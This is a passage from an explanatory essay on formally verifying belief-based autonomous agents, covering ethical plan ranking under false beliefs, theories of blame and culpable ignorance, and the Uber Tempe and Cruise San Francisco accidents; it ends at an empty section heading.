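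Liu and Lakemeyer prove that no algorithm can verify every belief program, even when the programs' actions have very simple effects. The problem becomes decidable if the property covers a fixed number of steps and does not put one probability claim inside another. In the coffee example, the robot's real starting position could be 0 or any of the infinitely many positions to its left. For a two-step property, these positions reduce to three groups: 0, −1, and everything further left. Prism can then check each group. The method does not cover whether the robot *eventually* believes it has found the coffee, because that property has no step limit. Liu and Lakemeyer work through the coffee program as an example but do not report using the method on a deployed robot.

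### Tracing an unsafe action to a false belief

The logics above are used to reason from an agent's beliefs to its actions. *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer* (Ahrenbach, 2017) instead uses a pilot's unsafe action to infer what information the pilot must have lacked.

The main example is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice probably blocked one of the probes that measure airspeed. The airspeed readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computer switched to a mode without some of its usual protection against stalling. The pilot then pulled the nose up sharply. Ahrenbach argues that the only explanation is that the pilot mistakenly believed the protection was still active.

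Let p be the condition that makes the action safe, here that the aircraft is in its normal mode and its readings consistently show cruising speed. The argument is then:

1. A pilot takes an action only if they believe it is safe, so the pilot believed p.
2. In fact p was false, so the pilot did not know p.
3. In this logic, someone who believes p also believes that they know p.
4. Beliefs must be consistent, and knowing something implies believing it. The pilot therefore did not know that they did not know p.

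The pilot lacked information without realizing it. The pilot also did not know that p was false, because a pilot who knew that would not have believed p. Ahrenbach checked the Air France case with Coq, a program for verifying proofs.

The same reasoning applies to Copa Airlines flight 201, which crashed in 1992. A faulty instrument showed the aircraft banking left, so the captain rolled it to the right and sent it into a steep dive. A backup instrument was working correctly. In the logic, the captain's action and the backup reading together imply that the captain had a false belief about what the backup showed.

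The "world" in these proofs consists mainly of the flight mode and the instrument readings, which Ahrenbach divides into ranges such as 0 to 10 degrees nose up. The model doesn't include the aircraft's real speed and angle, so if every instrument showed the same wrong speed, p could be true in the logic even though the action was dangerous.

The argument also depends heavily on its first step. If a pilot took an action they knew was dangerous, or moved the wrong control by accident, the logic would still imply that the pilot believed the action was safe.

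For a BDI agent, AJPF can prove the first step instead of assuming it. The cruise control agent was verified to satisfy □(A accelerate → B safe). If the car accelerates when the distance is not safe, and the deployed program works as verified, the agent must have falsely believed `safe`. An investigator can then look for a bad measurement, an outdated percept or an error in calculating the safe distance. AJPF has no counterpart to the third step, because a Gwendolen agent has no beliefs about what it knows.

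Ahrenbach proves that the axioms are sound but gives no procedure for deciding whether an arbitrary formula is true. The work analyses past accidents, although Ahrenbach was also building a prototype monitor for use in flight. When a pilot made an unsafe input, the monitor would work out which readings the pilot had missed and dim the less important displays until the pilot corrected the input.

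## What is left of an ethical guarantee when the beliefs may be false?

Sometimes every option open to an agent breaks some ethical rule. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, built a BDI agent for such cases and proved that it executes the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". This qualification covers the agent's beliefs about which plans it has and what each would do, as well as its beliefs about the situation.

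### How the agent ranks its plans

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, had already described the method for unmanned aircraft. Their language, Ethan, extends Gwendolen with a list of ethical principles, each ranked by how serious it is to violate. The agent normally uses its ordinary plans, which the team assumes are ethical. If none of these applies, or the agent has tried them without success, it requests new ones from an external planner. The planner labels each new plan with the principles it might violate, and the agent prefers the plan whose worst violation is less serious. If the worst violations tie, it moves down the ranks until one plan has fewer violations than the other.

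In one scenario, an aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up on a runway:

| Plan | Might violate (rank) |
|---|---|
| turn left | do not damage own aircraft (1), do not hit airport hardware (2) |
| turn right | do not damage own aircraft (1), do not hit people (3) |
| continue | do not hit a manned aircraft (4) |

The method ignores how likely a violation is and how bad it would be, so it gives a slight risk to one person the same label as near-certain harm to several people.

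To check such choices with AJPF, the team made the agent store the labels as beliefs. One property, from a scenario with an intruding aircraft, is (with simplified names):

□(B concern(hit_aircraft) → B others_violate(hit_aircraft))

The most serious violation in that scenario is hitting another aircraft. If the agent believes its chosen plan risks this, it also believes that every untried plan does. AJPF took 21 to 25 seconds to check each property of this kind.

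Dennis's lecture slides, *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, list what the team varied in the aircraft proofs: which principles each plan violates, which plans are available, and whether a plan succeeds. The agent must rank its plans correctly for every combination the environment supplies, so the result holds whether the labels are true or false.

### Where beliefs enter the theorem

In an invented example, an aircraft's engine is failing, and the planner offers two places to land. The example uses the principles from *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024), which rank harm to property as least serious (1), followed by damage to the aircraft (2), harm to animals (3) and harm to people (4).

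| Plan | The agent believes | Might violate |
|---|---|---|
| land in a ploughed field | the field is empty | damage to the aircraft (2) |
| land on a road | the road is busy | harm to people (4), harm to property (1) |

The road is smooth enough to spare the aircraft, but drivers may swerve and crash. The agent chooses the field, which is the right choice if its beliefs are true. We can now make each kind of belief false in turn:

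| False belief | What is really the case | Result | What the theorem still guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| a fact | children are in the field, and the camera has missed them | the aircraft hits a child | the field was the better choice if it was empty |
| a violation | the field is empty, but the aircraft will slide through a hedge into a playground | the aircraft hits a child | the field was the better choice according to the planner's labels |
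| a plan is missing | there is a disused airstrip within range, but the planner does not list it | the aircraft suffers needless damage | the field was the better of the two plans listed |
| a plan is impossible | the field is out of range | the aircraft comes down on houses | the field was the better choice if the aircraft could reach it |

The theorem holds in every row. It rules out only an agent that has these beliefs and chooses the road.

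Many safety properties tolerate false alarms, but a false alarm can make an agent that ranks plans choose a more harmful one. Suppose the field is empty and the camera reports people there. The field's violations are now ranked 4 and 2, and the road's are still ranked 4 and 1. Both plans have a violation at rank 4, but only the field has one at rank 2, so the agent lands on the busy road. To conclude that the agent picks the least harmful plan, engineers therefore need evidence that the planner predicts every violation a plan would cause and no others. Dennis and colleagues wrote a stand-in for each scenario, with the plans and labels already in it, instead of building a general planner, so their results provide no evidence about how well a real planner would predict harm.

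Beliefs also determine when the agent gives up on a plan. In the intruder scenario, another aircraft approaches head-on and the agent turns right, as the Rules of the Air require. If its sensor still reports the intruder ahead, the agent treats the plan as failed, rules it out for that goal, and turns left, which breaks the rule. If that also appears to fail, it returns to base, which the planner has labelled as risking a collision. A sensor stuck on "head-on" would take the aircraft through this sequence even if the first turn had worked, and at each step the agent would still be choosing the most ethical plan it had not yet tried.

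The agent may also never begin the ethical comparison. In the runway program, the agent believes that all is well unless it believes the brakes have failed. If the brake sensor is dead, the agent requests an ordinary take-off route and never asks for the plans with ethical labels.

### Checking the ranking and checking the rules

Dennis and Fisher distinguish two kinds of ethical property. Proving the first kind shows that a program correctly implements its ethical theory, which usually means that it always chooses the least unethical option according to that theory. The second kind is used to check, in specific scenarios, that the engineers gave the program the right rules.

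Like the ranking theorem, a proof for a robot that can intercept a person walking towards danger is about implementation. The robot compares its possible tasks using Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival third. For each law and each pair of tasks, AJPF tried all three possibilities: the first task is better, the second is better, or they are equal. It verified that if the robot chooses a task that breaks the third law, every other task breaks the first or second.

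One can prove that an agent follows its rules even when the rules are wrong. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* gives hitting a manned aircraft rank 4 in its text but rank 1 in its printed code for the runway, and the code reverses the other ranks too. This may be a misprint. But an agent that used the ranks in the code would continue straight towards the manned aircraft, and one could still prove that it followed its ranking.

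Scenario checks can find such errors. In an emergency landing scenario, AJPF varied which of four landing plans the aircraft had, and the team checked that the aircraft landed on a road only if it had no plan for landing in an empty field. Dennis and Fisher also describe a smart home that would not evacuate its residents during a fire at night. It used the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The designers had given "lights on" a value of −1, because lights use electricity, and "people are safe" a value of 10. People needed the lights to see their way out, so the evacuation used a bad consequence to achieve a good one, and the principle ruled it out.

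The smart home's beliefs were true, but its rules were at fault. A scenario check also takes the agent's beliefs as given. Engineers could repair the rules and prove that the house always attempts an evacuation when it believes there is a fire. The same proof would hold for a house with a dead smoke detector, which might not believe there is a fire when there is one.

### Which ethical rules survive best?

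A rule loses little if it refers only to what the agent believes, intends and communicates. Sincerity is a good example. In the satellite study, Dennis and colleagues proved that a follower reports that it is holding its assigned position only if it believes it is. With simplified names, the property is:

□(A send(leader, holding_position) → B holding_position)

AJPF checked it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. If the follower's position sensor is wrong, the report may be false but is still sincere.

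Even the sincerity that the formula requires is weaker than sincerity in ordinary life. A follower satisfies the formula if it never reports anything, or if it writes `holding_position` into its own store just before each report.

Rules about intention survive for the same reason. Suppose a rule forbids the agent to adopt a plan *in order to* hurt someone. The aircraft that hits a child in a field it believes is empty has not broken this rule, because its goal was to land. The principle of double effect combines conditions of this kind with conditions about the world:

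| Condition | Depends on | Can a false belief about the situation defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| the action is not bad in itself | the value the designers gave the action | no |
| no intended consequence is bad, and at least one is good | the designers' list of intentions and values | no |
| no bad consequence is a means to a good one | what causes what | yes |
| the good consequences outweigh the bad | what will actually happen | yes |

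False beliefs most weaken guarantees about outcomes, such as avoiding injury. A proof that an agent obeys "do not injure people" shows only that it will not choose a plan it believes might injure someone if it believes it has a better one. In *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, Menon and Alexander (2018) contrast ethical theories that judge outcomes with deontological theories, which require a system to follow stated duties and rules. Their example of such a rule is that the system must not injure anyone. An agent can't reliably keep this rule without knowing where people are, so false beliefs can undermine deontological guarantees too.

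Researchers can prove claims about outcomes by adding assumptions. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) studies a robot that tries to keep a person from falling into a hole. According to Dennis's slides, one result is that the person does not fall if the robot can always find a safe path to them when it believes they are in danger. The team also used Prism to calculate the probability of a fall.

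Sensor errors can also make an outcome unfair. Suppose the aircraft's camera detects cars well but often misses people lying in long grass. By preferring fields to roads, the agent moves risk from drivers to people in fields. Menon and Alexander argue that designers must explicitly justify transferring risk from one group to another, even if the total risk falls. The ranking theorem would not reveal this transfer, because the planner's labels would show no people in the field.

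### Does a verified ethical layer invite too much trust?

Some designs put the ethical reasoning in a separate component. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues describe a layer that moderates a robot's actions. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) propose an "ethical arbiter" that takes evidence from several other components, each responsible for one ethical concern. One advantage they give is that engineers could verify the arbiter separately from the accuracy of the evidence.

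One objection is that people may take "verified ethical reasoning" to mean that the robot will behave ethically. The qualification about beliefs is easy to drop. The verification section of *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* ends with the claim that "the agent will always make the most ethical choices", whereas the abstract of the 2016 article includes "to the best of its beliefs". This is evidence of loose wording, but not that anyone has trusted a robot too much because of it.

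Demonstrations can add to the problem by making the evidence look easy to obtain. Dennis and Fisher found that case studies in this field either gathered evidence in very simple ways or used an "oracle" that supplied it ready-made. They cite an ethical governor for autonomous weapons, a program that blocks unlawful attacks. Its designers called accurate target discrimination a major assumption of their research, and their case studies gave the governor in advance the information it needed.

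Verifying the agent's decisions separately from the other parts still shows where the remaining risk is. If the verified aircraft lands on a child, and the deployed program is the one AJPF checked, the agent did not misapply its ranking. Investigators can then concentrate on the camera, the planner's labels, the list of plans and the ranking itself. Engineers can also test these parts before an accident.

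This is a good reason to build the system in separate parts, but knowing which part carries the risk doesn't reduce it. In 2018 Dennis and Fisher called the gathering of varied evidence a "particularly under-explored aspect" of machine ethics, and Dennis's slides from 2023 still list as an open question how to get the information needed to start ethical reasoning. Until that improves, a certificate for the ethical layer would cover the part that researchers understand best. It should at least list the assumptions about facts, violations and available plans next to the theorem.

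### Ranking plans under uncertainty

The planner's yes-or-no labels also leave out degrees of certainty. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues point out in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) that earlier plan rankings treat the result of each action as certain. Their method assesses a decision in hindsight from each of its possible outcomes. An outcome gives grounds for regret if it violates a principle, another action could have avoided the violation, and the chosen action was more likely to cause it. The agent selects the action with the lowest probability of such regret.

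In the landing example, suppose the agent believes it has a 10 per cent chance of injuring someone if it lands in the field and a 90 per cent chance if it lands on the road. Under the method, an injury in the field is not grounds for regret, because the road was riskier. An injury on the road would be, so landing there has a 90 per cent chance of regret and the agent chooses the field.

This improves on a label that treats both risks alike, but the probabilities are beliefs too. If the camera misses people in long grass, the real risk in the field might be 95 per cent, and the agent would still choose the field. The same limit applies to *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025). It expresses ethical risk with fuzzy rules, in which a statement can be true to a degree, and gives a method for verifying those rules.

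### Duties to look again, to wait and to ask

People have duties to find things out before they act. *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know* (Pongiglione, 2021) gives the example of checking that nobody is behind your car before you reverse. Such a duty is hard to derive from a ranking based on the agent's current beliefs. Once the aircraft believes the field is empty, the label for landing there includes no harm to people, so the ranking gives the aircraft no reason to look again.

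Moral philosophers have debated a similar problem. In *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting*, Holly Smith (2014) argues that deontological theories that base duties on the agent's beliefs cannot correctly determine when someone ought to gather more information. *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information* (2016) defends these theories by developing principles for how much moral weight to give each action. In *The Problem of Ignorance*, Lee-Stronach (2020) argues that deontologists can use decision theory to evaluate the moral importance of information.

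A calculation of this kind could determine whether the aircraft should make a second pass over the field. Suppose the agent believes there is a 10 per cent chance that people are there and that landing would injure them. A second pass would reveal them for certain, and the aircraft could then land in a marsh, where it would hurt nobody. But there is a 2 per cent chance that the engine will stop during the pass and the aircraft will crash into people. The second pass therefore reduces the risk of injury from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. If the chance of such a crash were above 10 per cent, landing immediately would be safer.

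AJPF cannot do this calculation, but engineers could do it elsewhere and give the agent a percept such as `time_to_look`. They could then use AJPF to check duties like these, which are invented but use only AJPF's existing operators:

| Duty | Property |
|---|---|
| look again before landing | A look_again R ¬A land_field |
| wait when unsure, if there is time | □((B unsure ∧ B time_to_look) → ¬A land_field) |
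| ask when unsure, if someone can answer | □((B unsure ∧ B operator_available) → ◇A ask_operator) |

In the first row, R means that the agent issues the command to land in the field only after issuing the command to look again.

*Active Perception Within BDI Agents Reasoning Cycle* (Silva, Hübner and Becker, 2021) shows how to build checks like this into a BDI agent. The programmer marks the beliefs that need checking and can give them a lifetime. If the agent needs one of these beliefs to choose a plan, and the belief is missing or out of date, the agent first acts to obtain it and then restarts its reasoning cycle. In the paper's example, a drone carries a buoy to a drowning person. If the reported location is more than a minute old when the drone arrives, it looks for the person before dropping the buoy. If the person has gone, it flies to the next victim.

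Each check takes time and computing power, but an agent that checks too rarely acts on unreliable beliefs. Silva and colleagues say that the right balance depends on the application and how quickly the agent's surroundings change. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) describes a similar difficulty for people: a duty to question all one's beliefs seems poor advice, but a duty to reflect "to some reasonable degree" is too vague to help. A programmer has to choose a specific interval, such as one minute. An AJPF proof would have to treat the end of that minute as a percept that can arrive at any time.

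Waiting is useful only if the danger does not grow in the meantime. Holly Smith observes that people often can and should defer a moral decision until they have better information, but an aircraft with a failing engine may not be able to wait. The property for waiting therefore needs the condition `time_to_look`. If the agent wrongly believes it has time, it could keep circling until the engine stops.

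Asking a person can give a robot information that no camera could. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a home-support robot might check that a resident knows the dangers of smoking and, if so, let them smoke. For tests of AI agents, *Designing for Doubt* (2026) distinguishes stopping because information is missing from pausing for approval before a sensitive action. It also has a category for warning that the agent cannot tell whether an action worked. Requiring a similar warning from the nuclear robot would keep it from recording `stopped` as soon as it had sent the command.

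The duties to wait and to ask apply only if the agent believes it is unsure. If the camera reports an empty field with high confidence, the agent never gets the belief `unsure` and can land without waiting or asking. The table's duty to look again is stronger because it applies whatever the agent believes. Belief lifetimes also work when the agent isn't unsure, since a belief expires even if nothing contradicts it. But a second look helps only if it can reveal what the first one missed. If long grass hides the children from the camera, another photograph from the same angle will probably miss them too, while a heat sensor might detect them.

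## Is an agent blameless when it does harm on a false belief?

Fisher, Dennis and Webster call an agent "innocent" if it causes danger only because its beliefs were not accurate enough. An aircraft that lands on a child in long grass would be innocent in this sense if it believed the field was empty, but not if it believed the child was there.

They give two reasons for separating these cases: the difference can matter to the public, and few safeguards can protect people from a "vindictive" robot. The second reason is a good one. If a poor camera causes an accident, similar accidents will tend to happen in similar conditions, so engineers can reproduce the fault and improve the camera. But a better camera would make an aircraft more dangerous if it were looking for people to hit.

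But knowingly causing harm isn't always the wrong choice. In the runway scenario, every plan may break some ethical principle, so even an agent that ranks its plans correctly has to accept a known risk. And an agent that causes harm unknowingly can still be at fault, at least by the standards we apply to people.

### Between accident and intent

Criminal law has categories between a pure accident and deliberate harm. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code (1962), which influenced the law in many US states, distinguishes four levels of culpability. Here they are for an aircraft that hits a child in a field:

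| Level | State of the agent when it lands | Can AJPF rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| purpose | it lands in order to hit the child | yes, with a property about the agent's intentions |
| knowledge | it has another goal, but believes it will hit the child | yes, if the agent has a belief that represents this |
| recklessness | it believes there is a serious risk and disregards it without good reason | only if engineers supply a percept such as `risky` and decide when it applies |
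| negligence | it has no belief about the risk, but should have been aware of it | no |

Fisher, Dennis and Webster's distinction treats a negligent agent as innocent, because the agent did not know about the danger. They want to extend their proofs to probabilities, to show that an agent never chooses an action it believes is more likely than its other options to lead to a bad situation. Such a proof would cover some kinds of recklessness but not negligence, because a negligent agent lacks the belief that the proof would refer to.

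### Three senses of "ought"

Whether the agent did anything wrong depends partly on what it ought to have done, which can be judged by the facts, the evidence or the agent's beliefs. Frank Jackson's *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection* (1991) gives an example. Jill is a doctor, and her patient John has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it but not cure it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

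Suppose B is the cure. Jill ought to prescribe B given the facts, but A given her evidence, even though she knows that A is not the best of the three drugs. If a complete cure has a value of 10, partial relief 8 and death −1,000, then B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1,000, or −495, compared with 8 for A.

In a variant of the example, Jill misreads a label and becomes certain that C is the cure. Given her beliefs, she ought to prescribe C, which will kill John.

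Jackson thought the "ought" that matters most for action depends on the probabilities a person assigns at the time. This gives Fisher, Dennis and Webster some support, because a doctor can't act on facts she doesn't have. But nobody in the original case could have known which drug was the cure, whereas in the changed case Jill could have read the label again.

Jill would fail Fisher, Dennis and Webster's standard for people, because it requires them to consider all the information available and she had access to the label. That standard is stricter than the one their proofs verify, which covers only what the agent ought to do given its beliefs. If an aircraft's camera records a faint shape in the grass and the abstraction engine discards it, the system as a whole has access to that information but the agent does not.

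### The shipowner

*The Ethics of Belief*, an essay by the mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford (1877), is the classic argument against excusing people because their beliefs are sincere. In its example, a shipowner is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship has often needed repairs, and people have suggested to him that it may not be safe. He dismisses these doubts by reminding himself how many voyages it has survived, and comes to believe sincerely that it is sound. The ship sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

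Clifford holds the owner guilty of the passengers' deaths, because "he had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford adds that if the ship had arrived safely, the owner would have been just as guilty but "not found out".

Unlike the shipowner, a Gwendolen agent has no doubts to put aside, because it adopts each percept as a belief when it arrives. But its program can also add beliefs without evidence, as the nuclear inspection robot's does with `stopped`. If that robot's wheels keep turning, the false belief comes from the agent's own verified code, not from a faulty sensor. Under Fisher, Dennis and Webster's test, the agent would still be innocent, because its beliefs were inaccurate.

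The people around an agent can also make the shipowner's mistake. An engineering team might see in tests that the agent's camera misses people in long grass, remember how many landings have gone well, and sincerely conclude that the camera is good enough.

### Culpable ignorance

In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), Holly Smith divides cases like the shipowner's into two acts. In the first, which she calls the benighting act, a person fails to learn something they should have learned, or makes their knowledge worse. In the second, they do something wrong because of the resulting ignorance. In one of her examples, a doctor does not read the latest issue of a medical journal, then gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyesight. Reading the issue would have prevented the harm.

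In the landing example, the harmful act is the landing. The benighting act might have come a minute earlier, if the agent had time for a second pass and did not make one. AJPF can check for that if the engineers have written the duty to look again as a property. Or the benighting act might have happened two years earlier, when a team trained the camera's software without pictures of people in long grass. No property of the agent program would reveal this.

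Suppose two doctors skip the same article, but only one of them later treats a premature baby, and she harms it because she doesn't know what the article said. Both neglected the same duty, and philosophers disagree about whether bad luck makes the doctor who harmed the baby more blameworthy. The same question arises if two companies sell the same faulty camera for aircraft, but only one company's customer ever flies an aircraft that encounters a child in a field. A regulator doesn't have to settle this question, because it can inspect test data and find the benighting act, the earlier failure that leads to the false belief, before anyone is harmed.

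### Blame as expected responsibility

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) gives a mathematical definition of blame that makes the role of belief explicit. It begins with responsibility, which depends only on the facts. If an action is a cause of an outcome, its degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this action alone.

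The main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the winner's six voters has responsibility 1, because any one of them could have changed the result by switching sides. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before one vote became decisive, so each voter has responsibility 1/6.

Blame depends on the agent's epistemic state, which is the set of situations the agent considers possible before acting, with a probability for each. The degree of blame is the expected responsibility:

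blame = sum over those situations of (responsibility in the situation × its probability)

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. After the prisoner dies, the marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10. If the marksman with the live bullets had been certain that someone else had them, he would still have responsibility 1, but his blame would be 0.

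The degree of blame depends on which probabilities we use. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. Relative to what the doctor believed, the degree of blame is 0. A lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented, so the doctor should have known about it and measured the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high relative to what the doctor would have believed after doing so. The definition can use either epistemic state but does not determine which is appropriate, so lawyers would argue about that in court.

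We can do the same calculation for the aircraft, with invented figures. Suppose that 10 per cent of fields like this one have people in them, and that landing in one of those fields will injure someone. Suppose also that the camera misses people 30 per cent of the time and never gives a false alarm. When the camera reports an empty field, the chance that people are there is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.90), or about 3 per cent.

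| Epistemic state | Chance that people are in the field | Degree of blame |
|---|---|---|
| what the agent believed | 0 | 0 |
| what it should have believed, given the camera's error rate | about 3% | about 0.03 |
| what it would have believed after a second pass with a heat sensor that detected the people | 100% | 1 |

The top row needs an assumption about how certain the agent is, because a Gwendolen belief has no probability attached. If we treat "the field is empty" as certain, the agent's blame for hitting someone in the field is 0, even if the camera misses people 99 per cent of the time. A blame of 0 therefore doesn't show whether the agent's belief was reasonable.

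The other two rows differ widely, and the choice between them depends on whether the aircraft should have made the second pass. The fairer figure is 0.03 if the engine was about to stop, and 1 if there was plenty of time and a working heat sensor.

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternatives out of their definition, though they accept that moral judgement needs both. We cannot tell from a degree of blame of 0.03 for landing in the field whether the road would have been worse. In one of their examples, a child who pulls a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills their father has responsibility 1 but may have blame 0.

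Beckers (2023) gives another formal definition of responsibility, intended for AI systems, with a causal condition and an epistemic one. The epistemic condition is that the agent should have been aware, in some form, of the possible moral consequences of its action. This "should" is difficult to apply to a small program. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, the relevant kind of responsibility implies accountability, or being eligible for praise or blame. The people who wrote a Gwendolen agent's plans, trained its camera and approved it for use could have considered whether the camera was any good, but the agent could not have done so unless somebody had written a plan for it.

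### Does the fault pass to the people who built it?

Those people also have more information than the agent, because they can see the whole record of the camera's errors. Suppose a manager knows the error rates above and approves the camera for a fleet that will make 100 emergency landings in fields like this one. Each landing has a 3 per cent chance that people are present and the camera misses them. If the landings are independent, the chance of at least one injury is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. None of these injuries would have happened without the approval, so the manager's degree of blame for somebody being injured is about 0.95. The degree of blame for a single landing after the camera reported an empty field was 0.03.

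The approval may still have been the best decision available, if the aircraft would injure more people without the camera. The definition doesn't compare alternatives, so it can't be used to prove that the approval was wrong. But the manager can't claim to have been surprised, and would have to defend the decision by showing that the alternatives were worse.

Several people can share the fault without each having less of it. In the 6–5 election, each of the six voters in the majority has responsibility 1. Similarly, an engineer who trained a bad detector, a manager who ignored the test results and an operator who was not watching may each have been necessary for the accident.

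However, the people involved can also fairly be called "innocent" if a failure was so unusual that no reasonable test would have revealed it, because nobody could have been expected to know about it. Two accidents with self-driving cars show how investigators try to establish what people could have known. Neither car used a verified BDI agent, but in both cases we can ask whether the decision would have been right if the software's beliefs had been true.

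### Tempe, 2018

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, describes failures of both perception and the decision rule. The crash is often described only as a perception failure.

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a road with no crosswalk as the test car approached at 45 miles per hour. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her first as a vehicle, then at various points as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. According to *Blind Spot*, a newsletter article about the crash, each new classification reset the tracking system, so the software did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path.

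For more than four seconds, the software had no correct belief about where she was going. If nothing had been moving into the car's path, driving on would have been reasonable. So far, the case resembles that of the aircraft and the field.

About 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software correctly determined that a collision was imminent. But Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the crash, and to rely on the human operator to take over instead. *Blind Spot* reports that the developers had disabled emergency braking and steering because these functions behaved erratically, and that the system did not alert the operator to a controlled slowdown until a second later. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour and killed her.

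Without the rule, the car could have slowed down before it hit her. At 40 miles per hour, it was about 21 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the danger. If the brakes had taken half a second to respond and had then slowed the car at 7 m/s², a rough calculation puts the impact speed at about 27 miles per hour. A collision at that speed is still very dangerous, but pedestrians are much more likely to survive it.

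So the decision was wrong even though the belief was true. A belief-relative proof could exclude this kind of failure, but only if the property it proves is strong enough. "If the agent believes a collision is imminent, it eventually brakes" is too weak, because a slowdown that begins a fifth of a second before the impact satisfies it.

The braking rule also depended on the assumption that the operator was watching the road. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds to one second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that if she had been attentive, she would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

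Uber could have found out that this assumption was unreliable. A camera inside the car recorded the operator, but the company rarely reviewed such recordings. It had also switched off the car maker's collision warning and automatic braking during tests. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had gone from two operators per car to one less than five months earlier. These may be what Holly Smith calls benighting acts, or at least decisions that made ignorance more dangerous.

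Fortune also reported that, according to Uber, its revised software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. If so, the sensors had collected enough information, and the earlier software failed to use it. That is evidence about what the car should have believed given its sensor data, but it does not prove that Uber's engineers could have written the better software before the crash. The stronger case against the company is the NTSB's finding that it did not adequately manage the foreseeable risk from the system's limitations, including its inability to classify and predict the path of someone crossing away from an intersection.

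The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. These findings don't rank the parties by blame, because the NTSB investigates to prevent further accidents and does not assign fault. Most philosophers who write about blame, however, take it to be a response to what someone has already done. The courts also judge past conduct. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and only the operator faced criminal consequences, pleading guilty to endangerment in 2023.

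### San Francisco, 2023

The second accident fits the description "innocent" better, at least at first. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching more than 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

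The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the accident for the two companies, and its report (2024) includes a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The software therefore tried to move out of traffic, when it should have stayed where it was.

If another car had hit the taxi's side, pulling over would have been sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause a second crash. The decision was right given the belief. If a Gwendolen agent had been controlling the taxi, engineers could have proved □(B side_impact → ◇A pull_over), and the proof would have been valid throughout the accident.

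The evidence suggested otherwise. The software had detected the pedestrian before the first collision. After the second, one of the taxi's cameras showed her legs, which the software briefly detected but did not classify or track. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

Dennis and colleagues think proofs like theirs are important for deciding whether an agent would make the same decisions as a human operator who had the same information from its sensors. For this taxi, the answer depends on what we count as information. A person given only the message "side impact" might well have pulled over, but someone who had the camera images probably would not have.

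Jackson's example also shows a problem with the decision rule itself. Pulling over, like taking drug B or C, is slightly better than the alternative if a belief is true and disastrous if it is false. Staying still is like taking drug A. Suppose that dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane. The taxi should then pull over only if the chance that someone is underneath is less than about 1 in 1,000. A report of a side impact would have to be extremely reliable to justify pulling over, especially a few seconds after a pedestrian had disappeared in front of the car.

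It is therefore too lenient to ask only whether the rule would have been right if the belief had been true. Any rule that gambles on a belief will pass that test, because the test covers only the case where the belief is true. Engineers should also ask how often the belief will be false and how bad the result will be when it is. Cruise later recalled the software on 950 vehicles and changed it so that a car would stay where it was after a collision like this one.

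### When a false belief is not the explanation

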